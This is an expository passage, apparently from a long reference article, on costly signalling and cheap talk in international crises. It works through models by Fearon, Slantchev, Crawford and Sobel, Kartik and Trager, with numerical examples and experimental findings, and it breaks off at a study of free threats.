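In Fearon's model, neither leader knows the other's cost of war. States that find war very costly tend to back down early, so those that remain are increasingly likely to prefer war to retreat. Leaders learn from this whether an attack is rational, but by then one or both may no longer be willing to back down. Once a crisis has begun, publicly known differences in military strength or interests have no direct effect on who backs down, but relative audience costs do, and the side with the stronger domestic audience is always less likely to retreat. Fearon expected this to favour democracies, and suggested that it might also help two democracies understand each other's intentions better.

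Özyurt kept the structure of the game but changed what the states are uncertain about. Each state may now be a stubborn type that never backs down, for reasons unrelated to the prize or the cost of war, and an ordinary state can hold out in the hope of being mistaken for one. If each state in the example is stubborn with probability 0.1, Fearon's result holds: state 2, whose audience costs rise more slowly, backs down at once 70% of the time. But if that probability is 0.4, state 1 instead backs down at once 30% of the time, and state 2 never does.

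This happens because state 1 is losing more each day, so it will keep waiting only if state 2 is correspondingly likely to give up soon. Each day that state 2 holds out is then stronger evidence that it is stubborn, and it builds a reputation faster. This outweighs the disadvantage of its weaker audience when the odds that a state is stubborn exceed the ratio of the prize to the cost of war, here 1 to 2. Özyurt found that a higher level of audience costs always helps a state, but faster-rising costs may not.

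### Tying hands compared with sinking costs

Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands than by sinking costs, even though tying their hands creates a greater risk of war.

The island example needs one change to show this, because a pledge in it never leads to war. Suppose that one challenger in ten is determined. War is worth 0.1 to a determined challenger, so it issues a challenge even if it is sure that the defender will fight. The defender can't tell which kind of challenger it faces.

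| | Risk of war | Resolute defender's payoff | Irresolute defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 30% | 0.20 | 0 |
| Sunk cost of 0.36 | 3% | 0.56 | 0 |
| Binding pledge | 10% | 0.92 | 0.35 |

A sunk cost of 0.36 is now just enough to discourage irresolute defenders from sending the signal, since it would save them the island only nine times in ten. Only resolute defenders send it, and they fight only if the challenger is determined, so war follows 3% of the time. With a pledge, every defender is ready to fight, including those that would otherwise have given up the island without a fight, so war follows whenever the challenger is determined. Both types of defender still prefer the pledge, because it deters just as many challengers and they lose nothing by it unless a determined challenger turns up.

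In Slantchev's account of Fearon's model, where both sides have private information, war follows a defender's signal if the challenger is willing to fight. This risk is the same whether the signal was free or costly to send, but more defenders send a signal when it is free to send, so more crises carry the risk.

Fearon also found that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal, meaning that they never send one and then fail to fight. Slantchev calls the reasoning "all or nothing", because the challenger needs to know only whether the defender would fight, not exactly how much the island is worth to it. A resolute defender therefore sends a signal just strong enough to prove that it would fight, and a weaker one would invite resistance. With sunk costs, the result relies on the intuitive criterion and on some defenders valuing the issue enough to justify the expensive signal. If none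 do, some bluffing remains. With tied hands, it relies on leaders being able to make the penalty as large as they like.

Real leaders do bluff. Fearon treated this as a puzzle created by his results, because the inference that rules out bluffing looks plausible but evidently does not always operate.

Slantchev thinks the weak point is the assumption about penalties. For tied hands to work in the model, a leader must be able to make a peaceful retreat worse than a war, with all its destruction. It is also unclear why citizens would punish a leader for avoiding war, a question survey experiments have examined. And the penalty may not apply only to retreat, since leaders who lose wars can suffer far more than those who back down. In late 1990, the domestic audience even pushed against escalation. Most Americans opposed doubling the US force in Saudi Arabia, so President Bush offered direct talks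 with Iraq, which Saddam Hussein took as a sign of weakness. *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018) argues that a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects a lasting peace in return.

A pledge can also bind a leader and still end in disaster. Between 1959 and 1962, India's prime minister, Nehru, publicly committed himself not to negotiate with China over their disputed border, although he knew India could not take the territory by force. According to Slantchev, China believed him, gave up hope of talks, and attacked on 20 October 1962.

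### Threats that leave something to chance

None of this helps if war would be so terrible that no leader could ever choose it, as it would have been between the superpowers once each could absorb a first strike and still destroy the other. Schelling answered that a state can threaten to create a *risk* of war even if it would never start one deliberately. Slantchev illustrates this with two people in a boat who can't swim. A threat to capsize the boat wouldn't be credible, but either person can rock it and create a risk that it capsizes.

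Suppose the defender can arrange for a challenge to set off an accidental war with probability r before the defender can yield. The challenger's average payoff from challenging is then 0.2 - 0.7r, which is negative once r exceeds 2/7, or about 29%. An irresolute defender can therefore protect the island by creating a 30% risk of a war that it would never choose to fight. The risk leaves a resolute defender no worse off, because it would fight anyway.

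During the Berlin crisis of 1948–49, Soviet fighters flew dangerously close to Western transport planes. Shooting the transports down would have been too provocative, but the risk of a collision still put pressure on the West. One collision killed everyone aboard a British plane. The tactic failed when Britain sent armed escorts, because the Soviets would then have had to make the next move.

Slantchev worked out what happens when some defenders would also be willing to fight a deliberate war. These resolute defenders choose the maximum risk, because they lose nothing by it. Choosing less would reveal a defender as irresolute, so irresolute defenders who care enough about the issue choose the maximum too. At the maximum, war is certain if the challenger resists. Irresolute defenders can no longer back down at that point, so war is more likely than with sunk costs. The side willing to run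 the greatest risk does not always prevail, a point that Slantchev credits to the political scientist Robert Powell.

### Military moves

Mobilising an army costs money whatever happens next, so it looks like a sunk cost. In his 1994 article, Fearon doubted that the expense was large enough to deter an irresolute state from mobilising. Slantchev (2004), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, objected that this overlooks the purpose of mobilisation, which is to improve the chance of winning. Because a better chance of winning makes war more attractive relative to retreat, mobilising also ties the state's hands.

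Suppose the island's defender can spend 0.1 on troops that raise its chance of victory from 0.5 to 0.8. War is then worth 0.8 × 0.4 - 0.3 = 0.02 to an irresolute defender, not counting the money already spent. That is better than yielding, so the defender will fight, and the challenger stays away. If the defender had burned the 0.1 instead, the challenger would still have come three times in four.

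In Slantchev's model, both sides choose how much to mobilise. A state's chance of winning depends on its share of the total forces, adjusted for whether attackers or defenders have the advantage. Only the would-be attacker knows how much it values the territory. The risk of war can rise and then fall as that value increases, whereas it rises throughout in models where the chance of victory is fixed. Attackers that care little about the territory don't mobilise. Those that care moderately mobilise enough to make fighting worthwhile but not enough to make the other side give in, and they attack. Those that care most mobilise so heavily that the opponent gives up without a fight. In the published version, Slantchev (2005) also showed that bluffing is possible in equilibrium, contrary to Fearon's result for pure signals.

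This changes the explanation of war, because the uncertainty that leads each side to build up forces may be gone by the time fighting starts. By then, both sides are so heavily armed that they prefer war to retreat, and both know it. The model also weakens the case that democracies have a special advantage, since any government that can afford an army can commit itself in this way. An opponent can respond to mobilisation by mobilising too, but it can do very little about another leader's audience costs.

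The dissertation *Signaling or Safeguarding* models the choice between signals and finds that mobilisation can be better than tied hands because it also leaves the state better prepared to fight if deterrence fails. Mobilisation is most attractive to states that are averse to risk and pessimistic about deterrence.

### When paying proves nothing

So far the challenger has wanted the whole island. Now suppose the two sides can divide it, each part is worth its share of the whole, and the challenger makes a final demand. Each side has an even chance of winning a war. Fighting costs a resolute defender 0.1 and an irresolute one 0.4, so war is therefore worth 0.4 to the resolute defender and 0.1 to the irresolute one.

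A challenger that knows the defender is resolute demands 0.6, leaving the defender 0.4. If the challenger wrongly believes this defender is irresolute, it demands 0.9, and the defender refuses, fights and gets 0.4. The resolute defender gets 0.4 either way, so, as in Wolton's result, it will not bear any cost to signal. An irresolute defender keeps 0.4 if the challenger believes it is resolute and only 0.1 otherwise, so it would bear a cost of up to 0.3. Because the signal is worth more to the irresolute defender, no sunk cost can separate the two types.

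Sharing the gains from peace does not fix this. If war would cost the challenger 0.1, it would concede up to 0.6 of the island rather than fight. Suppose any settlement gives the defender a share halfway between 0.6 and the smallest share the challenger thinks it would accept. A resolute defender then keeps 0.5 if the challenger believes it is resolute and gets 0.4 by fighting if not, so a convincing signal is worth 0.1 to it. An irresolute defender keeps 0.5 if the challenger believes it is resolute and 0.35 if not, so the same signal is worth 0.15 to it. The irresolute defender would therefore accept any signaling cost that the resolute one would.

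A different problem with public pledges is that they may reveal resolve only when they also lead to war. Tarar and Leventoğlu (2008), in *Bargaining and Signaling in International Crises*, pointed out that nearly all models of costly signals assume an indivisible prize, although most real disputes are about things that states could divide. In their model, a leader chooses how large a share to demand in public and faces a penalty for settling for less. The pledge can reveal resolve only if it demands so much that the other side would rather fight than grant it. If the demand were smaller, the other side would concede, and an irresolute leader would make the same pledge.

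Moderate pledges can still prevent war, even when they don't reveal whether the defender is resolute. In the final-demand example, suppose that the challenger's own war cost is 0.1 and that it thinks the defender is resolute with probability 0.3. Without pledges, it demands 0.9, because that gets it 0.75 on average, compared with the 0.6 it could have for certain. War follows 30% of the time. Now suppose both types of defender pledge to keep at least 0.35 of the island, with a heavy penalty for accepting less. Even an irresolute defender will then refuse any offer much below 0.35, so the challenger can risk demanding at most about 0.65, which gets it only about 0.58 on average. It therefore settles for the certain 0.6 and there is no war, although it still thinks the defender is resolute with probability 0.3. Tarar and Leventoğlu concluded that public commitments are a tool for generating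 resolve and coercing an opponent, rather than for revealing existing resolve.

### Dynamic screening

The political scientist Noam Reich makes a broader objection to the idea that resolute states use costly signals to prove their resolve. He argues that the better a state expects to do in a war, the less it gains by avoiding one, and so the less it will sacrifice to win a concession peacefully. The states that expect to do worst in a war therefore have the most reason to send costly signals.

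Reich's *Dynamic Screening* develops this into a war of attrition between two states, each unsure of the other's resolve. At any moment a state can attack, concede or wait. Waiting is slightly costly because a crisis takes up leaders' attention and unsettles markets, and conceding becomes more costly the longer the crisis lasts. The most resolute states soon lose patience and attack. The least resolute concede early, for fear that their opponent is about to attack. Moderately resolute states therefore negotiate longest, and each side gradually comes to see the other as moderately resolute. Costly signalling would instead predict a sudden change of mind after a grand speech or a large mobilisation. Some crises never end, because both sides come to see conceding as too costly and war as unattractive.

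On this account, a state that invests heavily in a crisis looks hesitant, which is the opposite of what costly signalling predicts. Which is right depends partly on what makes a state resolute. In the original island example, resolute defenders accept costly signals because they value the island more. Suppose instead that both types value it at 1 and differ only in the cost of war, which is 0.3 for the resolute type and 0.6 for the irresolute type. War is still worth 0.2 to the resolute defender and -0.1 to the irresolute one, so, as before, only the resolute one fights if challenged. But keeping the island peacefully now gains the resolute defender 0.8 and the irresolute one 1. The irresolute defender would therefore be willing to burn more money than the resolute one to deter a challenge, so burning money would not be evidence of resolve.

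## When costless messages do carry information

Unlike the defenders on the island, some senders want to exaggerate only up to a point, so their costless messages can still convey some information.

### Vague messages and partly shared interests

Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, worked out how much such a sender can convey, in what most writers call the Crawford-Sobel model. To put its standard example in terms of a crisis, suppose that an ally under threat asks a patron for aid. The ally knows how serious the threat is. Call this t, a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The patron doesn't know t, but would like to send an amount of aid, a, equal to it. The ally would like t + b, where b is its bias, which both sides know. Each side loses the square of the distance between the aid and the amount it wants:

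patron's payoff = -(a - t)²

ally's payoff = -(a - t - b)²

Exact reports can't work here. If the patron took them at face value, an ally facing a threat of 0.3 would report 0.3 + b. If the patron subtracted b from every report, the ally would add 2b. But a message can be meaningful without being precise, as Farrell and Rabin explain. If the ally's messages can lead the patron to only a few different beliefs about the threat, the smallest exaggeration available may be too large to benefit the ally.

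In equilibrium, the ally divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals and reports only which interval t is in. The patron then sends the midpoint of that interval. Take three neighbouring boundaries, r, s and u. An ally exactly at s must be indifferent between reporting the interval below and the interval above, so the aid it wants, s + b, must lie halfway between the two midpoints:

s + b = ½ × [(r + s)/2 + (s + u)/2]

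Multiplying by 4 and rearranging gives

u - s = (s - r) + 4b

Each interval is therefore 4b longer than the one below it. The higher intervals have to be wide enough that an ally that exaggerates would get more aid than it wants.

This limits the number of intervals. If the first has length d and there are N of them, their lengths add up to Nd + 2N(N - 1)b, which must equal 1. Since d must be positive, the largest possible N is the largest whole number for which

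2N(N - 1)b < 1

With b = 0.12, two intervals are possible, because 4 × 0.12 = 0.48 is less than 1, but three are not, because 12 × 0.12 = 1.44 is more than 1. The first interval has length (1 - 0.48)/2 = 0.26, so the ally reports either "below 0.26" or "above 0.26". The patron sends 0.13 after the lower report and 0.63 after the higher one. An ally facing a threat of 0.2 wants 0.32, which is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the ally truthfully gives the lower report even though it will get less than it wants.

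| Ally's bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of first interval | Length of last interval | Patron's average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.13 | 0.53 | 0.016 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.26 | 0.74 | 0.035 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.083 |

When b is 0.25 or higher, only babbling remains. At 0.25, the ally's interests still overlap with the patron's, since an ally facing a mild threat would not want the maximum aid. But wherever the patron drew a line between "mild" and "serious", some allies just below it would call their threat serious.

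Equilibria with fewer intervals also exist, including babbling, but before the ally learns t, both sides prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals. The ally's average loss is always the patron's plus b², so more informative reports help both sides equally. Crawford and Sobel also showed, under somewhat more general assumptions, that if the two sides coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals, the receiver does better as the sides' preferences become more similar.

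Resolve is harder to convey credibly through talk than the size of a threat, because even the least resolute defender wants the challenger to think it is completely resolute. Talk in a crisis can therefore be informative only if the speaker has some other reason to be honest.

### A reputation for honesty

The political scientist Anne Sartori argued in 2002 and 2005 that costless messages can carry information when states expect later disputes. In her theory, a state caught bluffing loses its reputation for honesty, and opponents then discount what it says. A state may therefore admit that it won't fight over a minor issue so that others will believe it when it says it will fight over a major one.

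Suppose the island's defender faces a series of disputes, each with a new challenger, and is resolute in 30% of them. While challengers believe what it says, it gets 1 when it is resolute and 0 when it admits it is not, or 0.3 on average. Once they stop believing it, they always come, and its average falls to 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Being believed is therefore worth 0.24 per dispute, while a successful bluff is worth 0.4 at once. If challengers discover half of all bluffs, the defender does better by being honest as long as they ignore what it says for at least four disputes after discovering one. If they discover only one bluff in ten, they must ignore it for at least 17.

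Sartori's example is President Johnson, who in 1968 distinguished American interests in Czechoslovakia from those in Berlin. An empty threat over Czechoslovakia would have made his commitment to Berlin less credible.

Honesty that depends on reputation is weakest when the stakes are high, because the temptation to bluff grows with the value of the issue while the value of credibility in later disputes stays the same. A leader who expects few later disputes also has little to lose by bluffing. Scholars disagree about whether states build up reputations for honesty at all. Trager (2010), in *Diplomatic Calculus in Anarchy*, thinks the diplomatic record supports the idea that they do, but that reputation can't explain some private messages that plainly changed the other side's beliefs.

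In the autumn of 1876, for example, Russia asked Germany what it would do if Russia went to war with Austria-Hungary. Germany replied through private channels that it could not guarantee its neutrality, and that a lasting weakening of Austria would be against its interests. The reply was costless, no domestic audience heard it, and it was so noncommittal that Germany could have backed down later without anyone calling it a bluff. Yet from then on Russia took German support for Austria into account.

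### Threats that may provoke the target

Trager's explanation is that even a tacit German threat could have pushed Russia into an alliance with France, Germany's chief rival. Both governments understood this, so Germany's willingness to take the risk was evidence that it cared about Austria. In most models of crises, a threatened state can only stand firm or give in, but real states can also arm, find new allies, strike first or make trouble elsewhere. After Kennedy and Khrushchev threatened each other over Berlin in June 1961, for example, Khrushchev approved most of a KGB plan to tie down American resources in other parts of the world.

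Such a threat is still cheap talk, because any harm to the sender comes from how the receiver chooses to respond.

The same mechanism can work in the island example. Suppose that half of all challengers would respond to a credible claim of resolve by joining a hostile alliance, which lowers the defender's payoff by 0.5, and then come anyway. The other half would stay away. An irresolute defender that claims to be resolute gets 0.4 if the challenger stays away and -0.5 if it comes, or -0.05 on average, so it prefers to admit the truth and get 0. A resolute defender that makes the claim gets 1 if the challenger stays away and 0.2 - 0.5 = -0.3 if it comes, or 0.35 on average, which is better than the 0.2 it gets by keeping quiet and fighting. Only resolute defenders therefore make the claim, even though it is costless.

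The claim carries information only if the alliance lowers the defender's payoff by between 0.4 and 0.8. Irresolute defenders also make the claim if the loss is smaller, and resolute defenders don't make it if the loss is larger.

Trager's model has three stages. The deterring state makes a costless threat or says nothing. The target then decides whether to take an action that the deterring state opposes, and whether to prepare for war. Finally, each side decides whether to attack. In the worked example, the target initially thinks there is a 14% chance that the deterring state would fight over the issue. The deterring state makes a threat 46% of the time. After a threat, the target raises its estimate to 31% and backs down with probability 66%. If it doesn't back down, it prepares for war and attacks. Without a threat, the target lowers its estimate to zero and never backs down.

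The example depends on neither side being too sure about the other. If the target is very likely to concede, even irresolute states will make threats, so threats become uninformative. If the target is very likely to prepare, resolute states will hide their intentions to fight an unprepared opponent. Trager calls some of the resulting wars "diplomatically avoidable", because the target would have given in to a threat that the state chose not to risk. Israel's attack on Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 illustrates the motive for silence. A warning would probably have led Iraq to mobilise its air defences instead of stopping construction.

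A more technical weakness is that the target in this model can take only one fixed action. A target that had armed itself might instead demand more and get it without a war. Trager acknowledges that the target would then never attack, and that threats would stop being informative unless the states also cared about how risky the outcome was.

A similar mechanism can work for third parties. Trager (2024) argues in *Diplomatic Signaling among Multiple States* that a state's costless statement of support for a "protégé" can be credible because it emboldens the protégé, which may then take more risks. A state that did not intend to help would have reason to avoid encouraging those risks.

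### What a demand leaves out

A state can also convey its resolve by what it demands. In 1859, Austria demanded that Piedmont disarm, and refused a compromise under which Austria would have pulled back its own troops in return. The British ambassador concluded that Austria would not settle for less. *How the scope of a demand conveys resolve* (Trager, 2013) suggests he probably reasoned that Austria must have been willing to fight for the larger demand, because it had given up a compromise that Piedmont was much more likely to accept. He may also have thought that Austria would not want to be caught bluffing, but this doesn't explain why he believed this particular threat, since the same is true of threats that statesmen don't believe.

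The argument requires that a larger demand be riskier even when the other side believes it. In an illustration with numbers that are not Trager's, a full concession is worth 1 to a state and a compromise is worth 0.5. The opponent grants a compromise 80% of the time when asked for one, and a full concession 30% of the time. If it refuses a full concession, it offers nothing, because it believes a compromise would not prevent war. A state that would never fight averages 0.4 by asking for a compromise and 0.3 by asking for a full concession, so it asks for the compromise. A state that would fight even after getting a compromise has no reason to settle for one, so making the larger demand reveals its resolve.

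The irresolute state can always avoid war by backing down if the opponent refuses. It asks for less because demanding everything might get it nothing. But if the opponent grants full demands more than 40% of the time, the irresolute state will also demand everything, and the opponent can no longer tell it from a resolute one.

The argument also holds only if both sides share the gains from avoiding war, which they do not in Fearon's game. Otherwise, a state willing to fight values a compromise no more than war, so it loses nothing by demanding more.

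When the dispute involves several issues, a state can make one claim more credible by giving up another. At Vienna in 1961, Kennedy told Khrushchev "We are not now talking about Laos" to persuade him that the United States would not make concessions over Berlin. Trager (2010), in *Multi-Dimensional Diplomacy*, gives an example with two issues, each important to each side with probability 0.6. Peace is worth 50 to a side that gets its way on both, and war is worth 20. The sender loses 35 if it gives up an important issue and 5 if it gives up an unimportant one, so it would rather fight than give up an important one. For the target, the losses are 15 and 5.

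If the sender says that only one issue matters, the target concedes that issue and keeps the other. If the sender says that both matter, the target concedes both with probability 64% and otherwise concedes neither. The sender's average payoffs are then:

| What matters to the sender | If it names one issue | If it says both matter |
|---|---|---|
| One issue | 45 | 39.2 |
| Both issues | 20 | 39.2 |
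| Neither issue | 45 | 46.4 |

In the top row, the sender names the one issue that matters to it. It tells the truth because claiming both issues would risk a war over something it could have had for certain. A sender that cares about neither issue still bluffs, but a claim that both matter raises the target's belief that both matter from 36% to 69%.

Talk greatly reduces the risk of war here. With messages, the sender fights only when both issues matter to both sides, which happens 13% of the time. Without them, war would follow about half the time, because the target often concedes the wrong issue or too little. That figure assumes that a target concedes only one issue when it is indifferent between giving up one and giving up both, as in Trager's account. If such targets conceded both, the risk without talk would be about 22%.

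This works only if the two issues are really separate and the other side finds it plausible that the sender cares about only one of them. Offering to trade one issue for another can also look like weakness, as the political scientist James Morrow argued in 1992.

### Informative talk can make war more likely

Reducing uncertainty does not always reduce the risk of war. In one example from Trager's model of threats and preparations, the deterring state makes a threat 46% of the time, and 34% of those threats lead to war, so the overall risk is about 16%. If that state could say nothing, the target would go ahead unprepared, and war would follow 14% of the time. Talk makes war slightly more likely in this example, although this kind of communication reduced conflict overall in Trager's simulations.

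The political scientist Michael Joseph argued in *A Little Bit of Cheap Talk Is a Dangerous Thing* (2021) that states can communicate their intentions persuasively and still raise the risk of war.

Costless messages can make war more likely, as a simple example shows. Suppose a state will attack its rival if it puts the probability that the rival is hostile above 0.5. Its prior is 0.4, so without talk there is no war. Now suppose the rival sends one of two messages, each half the time. One lowers the state's estimate to 0.2 and the other raises it to 0.6, so the state attacks half the time. The rival must have some reason to send the alarming message, such as the hope that a demand will win a concession from a different kind of opponent.

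The effect depends on how suspicious the state is initially. With a prior of 0.6, it would attack if there were no talk. Messages that left its belief at 0.4 half the time and 0.8 the other half would halve the risk of war.

### Announcing what one intends to do

Besides describing what it already knows, such as its resolve, a sender can announce what it is going to do. Farrell and Rabin propose two tests for whether to believe such an announcement. It is *self-committing* if the sender would want to carry it out once the receiver believed it. It is *self-signalling* if the sender wants the receiver to believe it only when it is true.

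In their example, Susan and Roberto want to eat together at one of three restaurants they like equally. If Susan says "I'm off to Eatery 2", the announcement passes both tests. If Roberto believes her, he will go there, so she will want to go there too. If she were going somewhere else, she would not want to send him to Eatery 2.

In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to cooperate fails both tests. Suppose two partners get 7 each if both work hard and 6 each if neither does. If only one works hard, that partner gets 5 and the other gets 8. Each does better by slacking, whatever the other does, so a partner that promises to work hard has no reason to keep the promise. It also wants the other to believe the promise, whether or not it is true.

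The stag hunt is a harder case. Two hunters, Artemis and Calliope, each choose between stag and rabbits, and catching a stag takes both of them. In each cell, Artemis's payoff comes first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| Artemis hunts stag | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| Artemis hunts rabbits | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

Two states face a similar choice when each would prefer to keep its army at home but fears being the only one to do so.

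If Artemis says "I will hunt stag" and thinks Calliope believes her, she will want to hunt stag, because she then gets 9 instead of 8. This makes the announcement self-committing. But it is not self-signalling, because even if Artemis plans to hunt rabbits, she wants Calliope to hunt stag so that she gets 8 instead of 7. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that Calliope should therefore ignore the announcement. Farrell and Rabin acknowledged the strength of this argument, but suspected that talk would still help the hunters coordinate a good deal.

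If Calliope thinks Artemis will hunt stag with probability p, hunting stag is worth 9p to her and hunting rabbits is worth 8p + 7(1 - p), so she joins the stag hunt only if p is above 7/8. If she starts at even odds, the announcement will persuade her only if an Artemis who plans to hunt stag is more than seven times as likely to make it as one who plans to hunt rabbits. A small change in the payoffs would remove Aumann's objection. If hunting rabbits while the other player hunts stag were worth 6 instead of 8, an Artemis who planned to hunt rabbits would want Calliope to do the same, and the announcement would be self-signalling.

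In the island example, "I will fight if you come" is not self-signalling, because an irresolute defender also wants the challenger to believe it. The message also isn't self-committing for an irresolute defender, who would still yield if the challenger came.

Announcements can also fail to coordinate two people who want to spend the evening together, if each announces a different place. Farrell and Rabin compare this to two people on a pavement who keep stepping the same way to let each other pass. More rounds of talk can help, but arguing over where to go may use up some of the gains from coordination.

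### When lying has a cost

All these models assume that a lie costs no more than the truth. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik 2008) adds a cost that the sender bears for saying something false, whatever the receiver does. This lying cost might be the expected penalty from an audit, the effort of faking evidence or a dislike of lying. The model is otherwise the same as Crawford and Sobel's.

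In the example of the ally and the patron, suppose the ally faces a threat of t but claims it is c, at a cost of k(c - t)². A higher k makes lying more costly. The ally always exaggerates a little, because a small lie costs almost nothing. The patron expects this and discounts the claim. An ally that told the truth would then seem to face a milder threat than it does, so even an ally that would prefer to be honest has to exaggerate.

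As long as different allies make different claims, the patron can work out the true threat from the claim. The claims must rise with t at the rate

dc/dt = b / (k(c - t))

At this rate, the benefit of seeming slightly more threatened exactly offsets the cost of a slightly bigger lie. If an ally facing no threat at all tells the truth, the solution is

c - t = (b/k) × (1 - e^(-kc/b))

The exaggeration is therefore smaller than b/k. But the claims reach the maximum of 1 before t does, so allies facing the most serious threats have little or no room to exaggerate. In the equilibria Kartik studies, allies facing threats below some cutoff make claims that reveal exactly how serious the threat is, while those above it all make the highest claim.

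Suppose the bias b and the lying-cost parameter k are both 0.3. Without lying costs, this bias would leave only babbling. With lying costs, the patron learns the threat t exactly whenever it is below a cutoff of about 0.24. An ally facing a threat of 0.1 claims 0.48, and the patron correctly sends 0.1. If the ally honestly claimed 0.1, the patron would take the threat to be about 0.005, because it expects exaggeration. Allies facing threats above the cutoff all claim 1, and the patron sends 0.62. If k is ten times as large, the cutoff rises to about 0.85, and no ally below it exaggerates by more than 0.1.

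In this example, talk without lying costs is informative only when b is below 0.25, and lying costs raise that limit to k + 0.25. Reports approach the truth as k grows. As k approaches zero, claims become extremely inflated, and every sender makes the highest claim if the bias is large enough. Laboratory subjects often reveal more than standard cheap-talk theory predicts, and Kartik notes that lying costs could explain this.

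A credulous receiver can have much the same effect as a lying cost. If the patron might take a claim literally, an ally has reason to avoid claims that would bring it far more aid than it wants. A 10% chance of credulity works like a k of about 0.11, except that the ally then loses least by claiming t + b rather than the truth.

A sender may gain nothing by staying silent to avoid lying costs. For senders that always want to seem as high a type as possible, Kartik found equilibria in which the receiver treats silence as a sign of the lowest type.

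Applying the model to resolve suggests that talk is more useful for identifying weak states than for ranking strong ones, because the strongest all make the same maximum claim. The cost of lying also has to be large enough to matter. Suppose that in the island example a false claim of resolve costs an irresolute defender 0.2. It still bluffs three times in seven, and the challenger comes half the time after a claim of resolve, just as with a sunk cost of 0.2. But a resolute defender incurs no cost because it is telling the truth, so it gets 0.6 instead of the 0.4 it got with the sunk cost. If a false claim costs just over 0.4, irresolute defenders stop bluffing, and a resolute defender keeps the full value of the island by saying that it will fight.

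## Experiments with human subjects

In the Crawford-Sobel model, a sender that cares only about its payoff reveals the truth only as far as its interests overlap with the receiver's. In laboratory versions of the game, senders convey more true information than the model's most informative equilibrium predicts, which economists call over-communication. Receivers also believe more of what they hear than it predicts.

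### Honest senders and trusting receivers

In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) tested the model with 92 people, mostly undergraduates, at the University of California, Los Angeles. In each round, a sender saw a secret number, which was equally likely to be 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9, and sent a receiver a message about it. The receiver then chose any whole number from 1 to 9. The receiver earned most by choosing the secret number, while the sender earned most if the receiver chose the secret number plus a bias that both players knew. Each player earned 110 - 10x^1.4 points, where x was the distance between the receiver's choice and the best choice for that player. Players switched roles at random and no two met more than once, so nobody could build a reputation with a partner.

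At a bias of 0.5, complete honesty is an equilibrium, but at a bias of 4 the only equilibrium is babbling. The table shows the correlation between the secret number and the messages, and between the messages and receivers' choices, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship.

| Bias | Number and message, predicted | Number and message, found | Message and choice, predicted | Message and choice, found |
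|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 1.2 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| 4 | 0.00 | 0.39 | 0.00 | 0.54 |

Messages became less informative as the bias grew, as the theory predicts. But at every bias above 0.5, senders revealed more than they would in equilibrium. The 580 rounds with a bias of 4 show what they were doing:

| Message | Times sent | Average secret number | Receivers' average choice |
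|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31 | 2.9 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 53 | 3.8 | 4.1 |
| 5 | 80 | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| 7 | 84 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 9 | 332 | 6.0 | 6.6 |

In equilibrium, the secret number would average 5 after every message, and receivers would always choose 5. Most of the messages senders actually sent were "9", but a message of "1" was usually true. Receivers discounted the larger numbers, but not by enough, and averaged 65.8 points a round. They could have expected about 71.6 by ignoring every message and always choosing 5. Senders averaged 36.9, compared with 29.5 in equilibrium.

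To test whether receivers were simply deferring to someone who knew more, Cai and Wang ran a session in which the sender's own information was unreliable 10% of the time. Over-communication persisted. It also did not fade in a 31-round session with a constant bias of 4. The published article, *Overcommunication in strategic information transmission games* (2006), reports the same main findings.

One explanation is that people think only a few steps ahead. Suppose the bias is 4 and the secret number is 3. The simplest senders say "3", and the simplest receivers believe them. A sender who expects to be believed says "7", the number they want the receiver to choose. A receiver who expects this subtracts 4 from the message. A sender who expects the subtraction says "9" whatever the secret number is. Cai and Wang could place about three quarters of their subjects at one of these levels of reasoning.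 This also explains why the secret numbers were so low when senders said "5". The number was 1 in 44% of those cases, because a sender who saw a 1 wanted the receiver to choose 5.

Another explanation is that people dislike lying, as in Kartik's model. Blume, Lai and Lim (2020), whose survey of these experiments is also called *Strategic Information Transmission*, describe a study in which senders' pupils dilated more when they told bigger lies, which might reflect guilt or just mental effort. Another study in the survey fitted a model that included both explanations, and found that limited reasoning mattered more than honesty. In a crisis, a receiver has some reason to believe senders who dislike lying, because their words are not really costless. But if receivers are merely failing to think far enough ahead, a more calculating sender can exploit them.

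Blume, Lai and Lim found over-communication throughout the literature on games with one sender and one receiver, except in one experiment that had a market for the sender's information. Hsieh and Wang (2016), in *Cheap Talk Games*, found it again in Taiwan, although behaviour was closer to equilibrium in a simpler game with only three possible numbers. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* reviews 25 years of such experiments and describes senders as naively adding some amount to the truth, which lets receivers infer more than they could in equilibrium.

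Repeated play does not always affect honesty in the same way. In one game that Blume, Lai and Lim describe, an honest pattern of communication was still stable after 40 rounds, even though no equilibrium supports it. In another, two senders with secret biases advised the same receiver, and their exaggeration grew over time until communication broke down.

The survey also covers markets, where buyers and sellers have an obvious reason to misstate what they would accept. When each side knew only its own valuation, talking let them realise more of the possible gains from trade than any equilibrium allows. But when only the seller knew the quality of an asset, talk increased trade mainly because gullible buyers overpaid, so more agreements don't prove that people told each other the truth.

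### Free threats

Most of these senders wanted to exaggerate only up to a point, whereas every defender on the island wants the challenger to stay away. Tingley and Walter (2011), in *Can Cheap Talk Deter?*, studied a game much closer to the island case. A defender faced eight challengers in turn, each of whom could enter or stay out. One defender in three was strong and earned more by fighting an entrant than by giving way. A weak defender earned 160 for giving way and 70 for fighting. Each challenger could see how the defender had responded to earlier entrants, so a weak defender might fight early to discourage later challengers.

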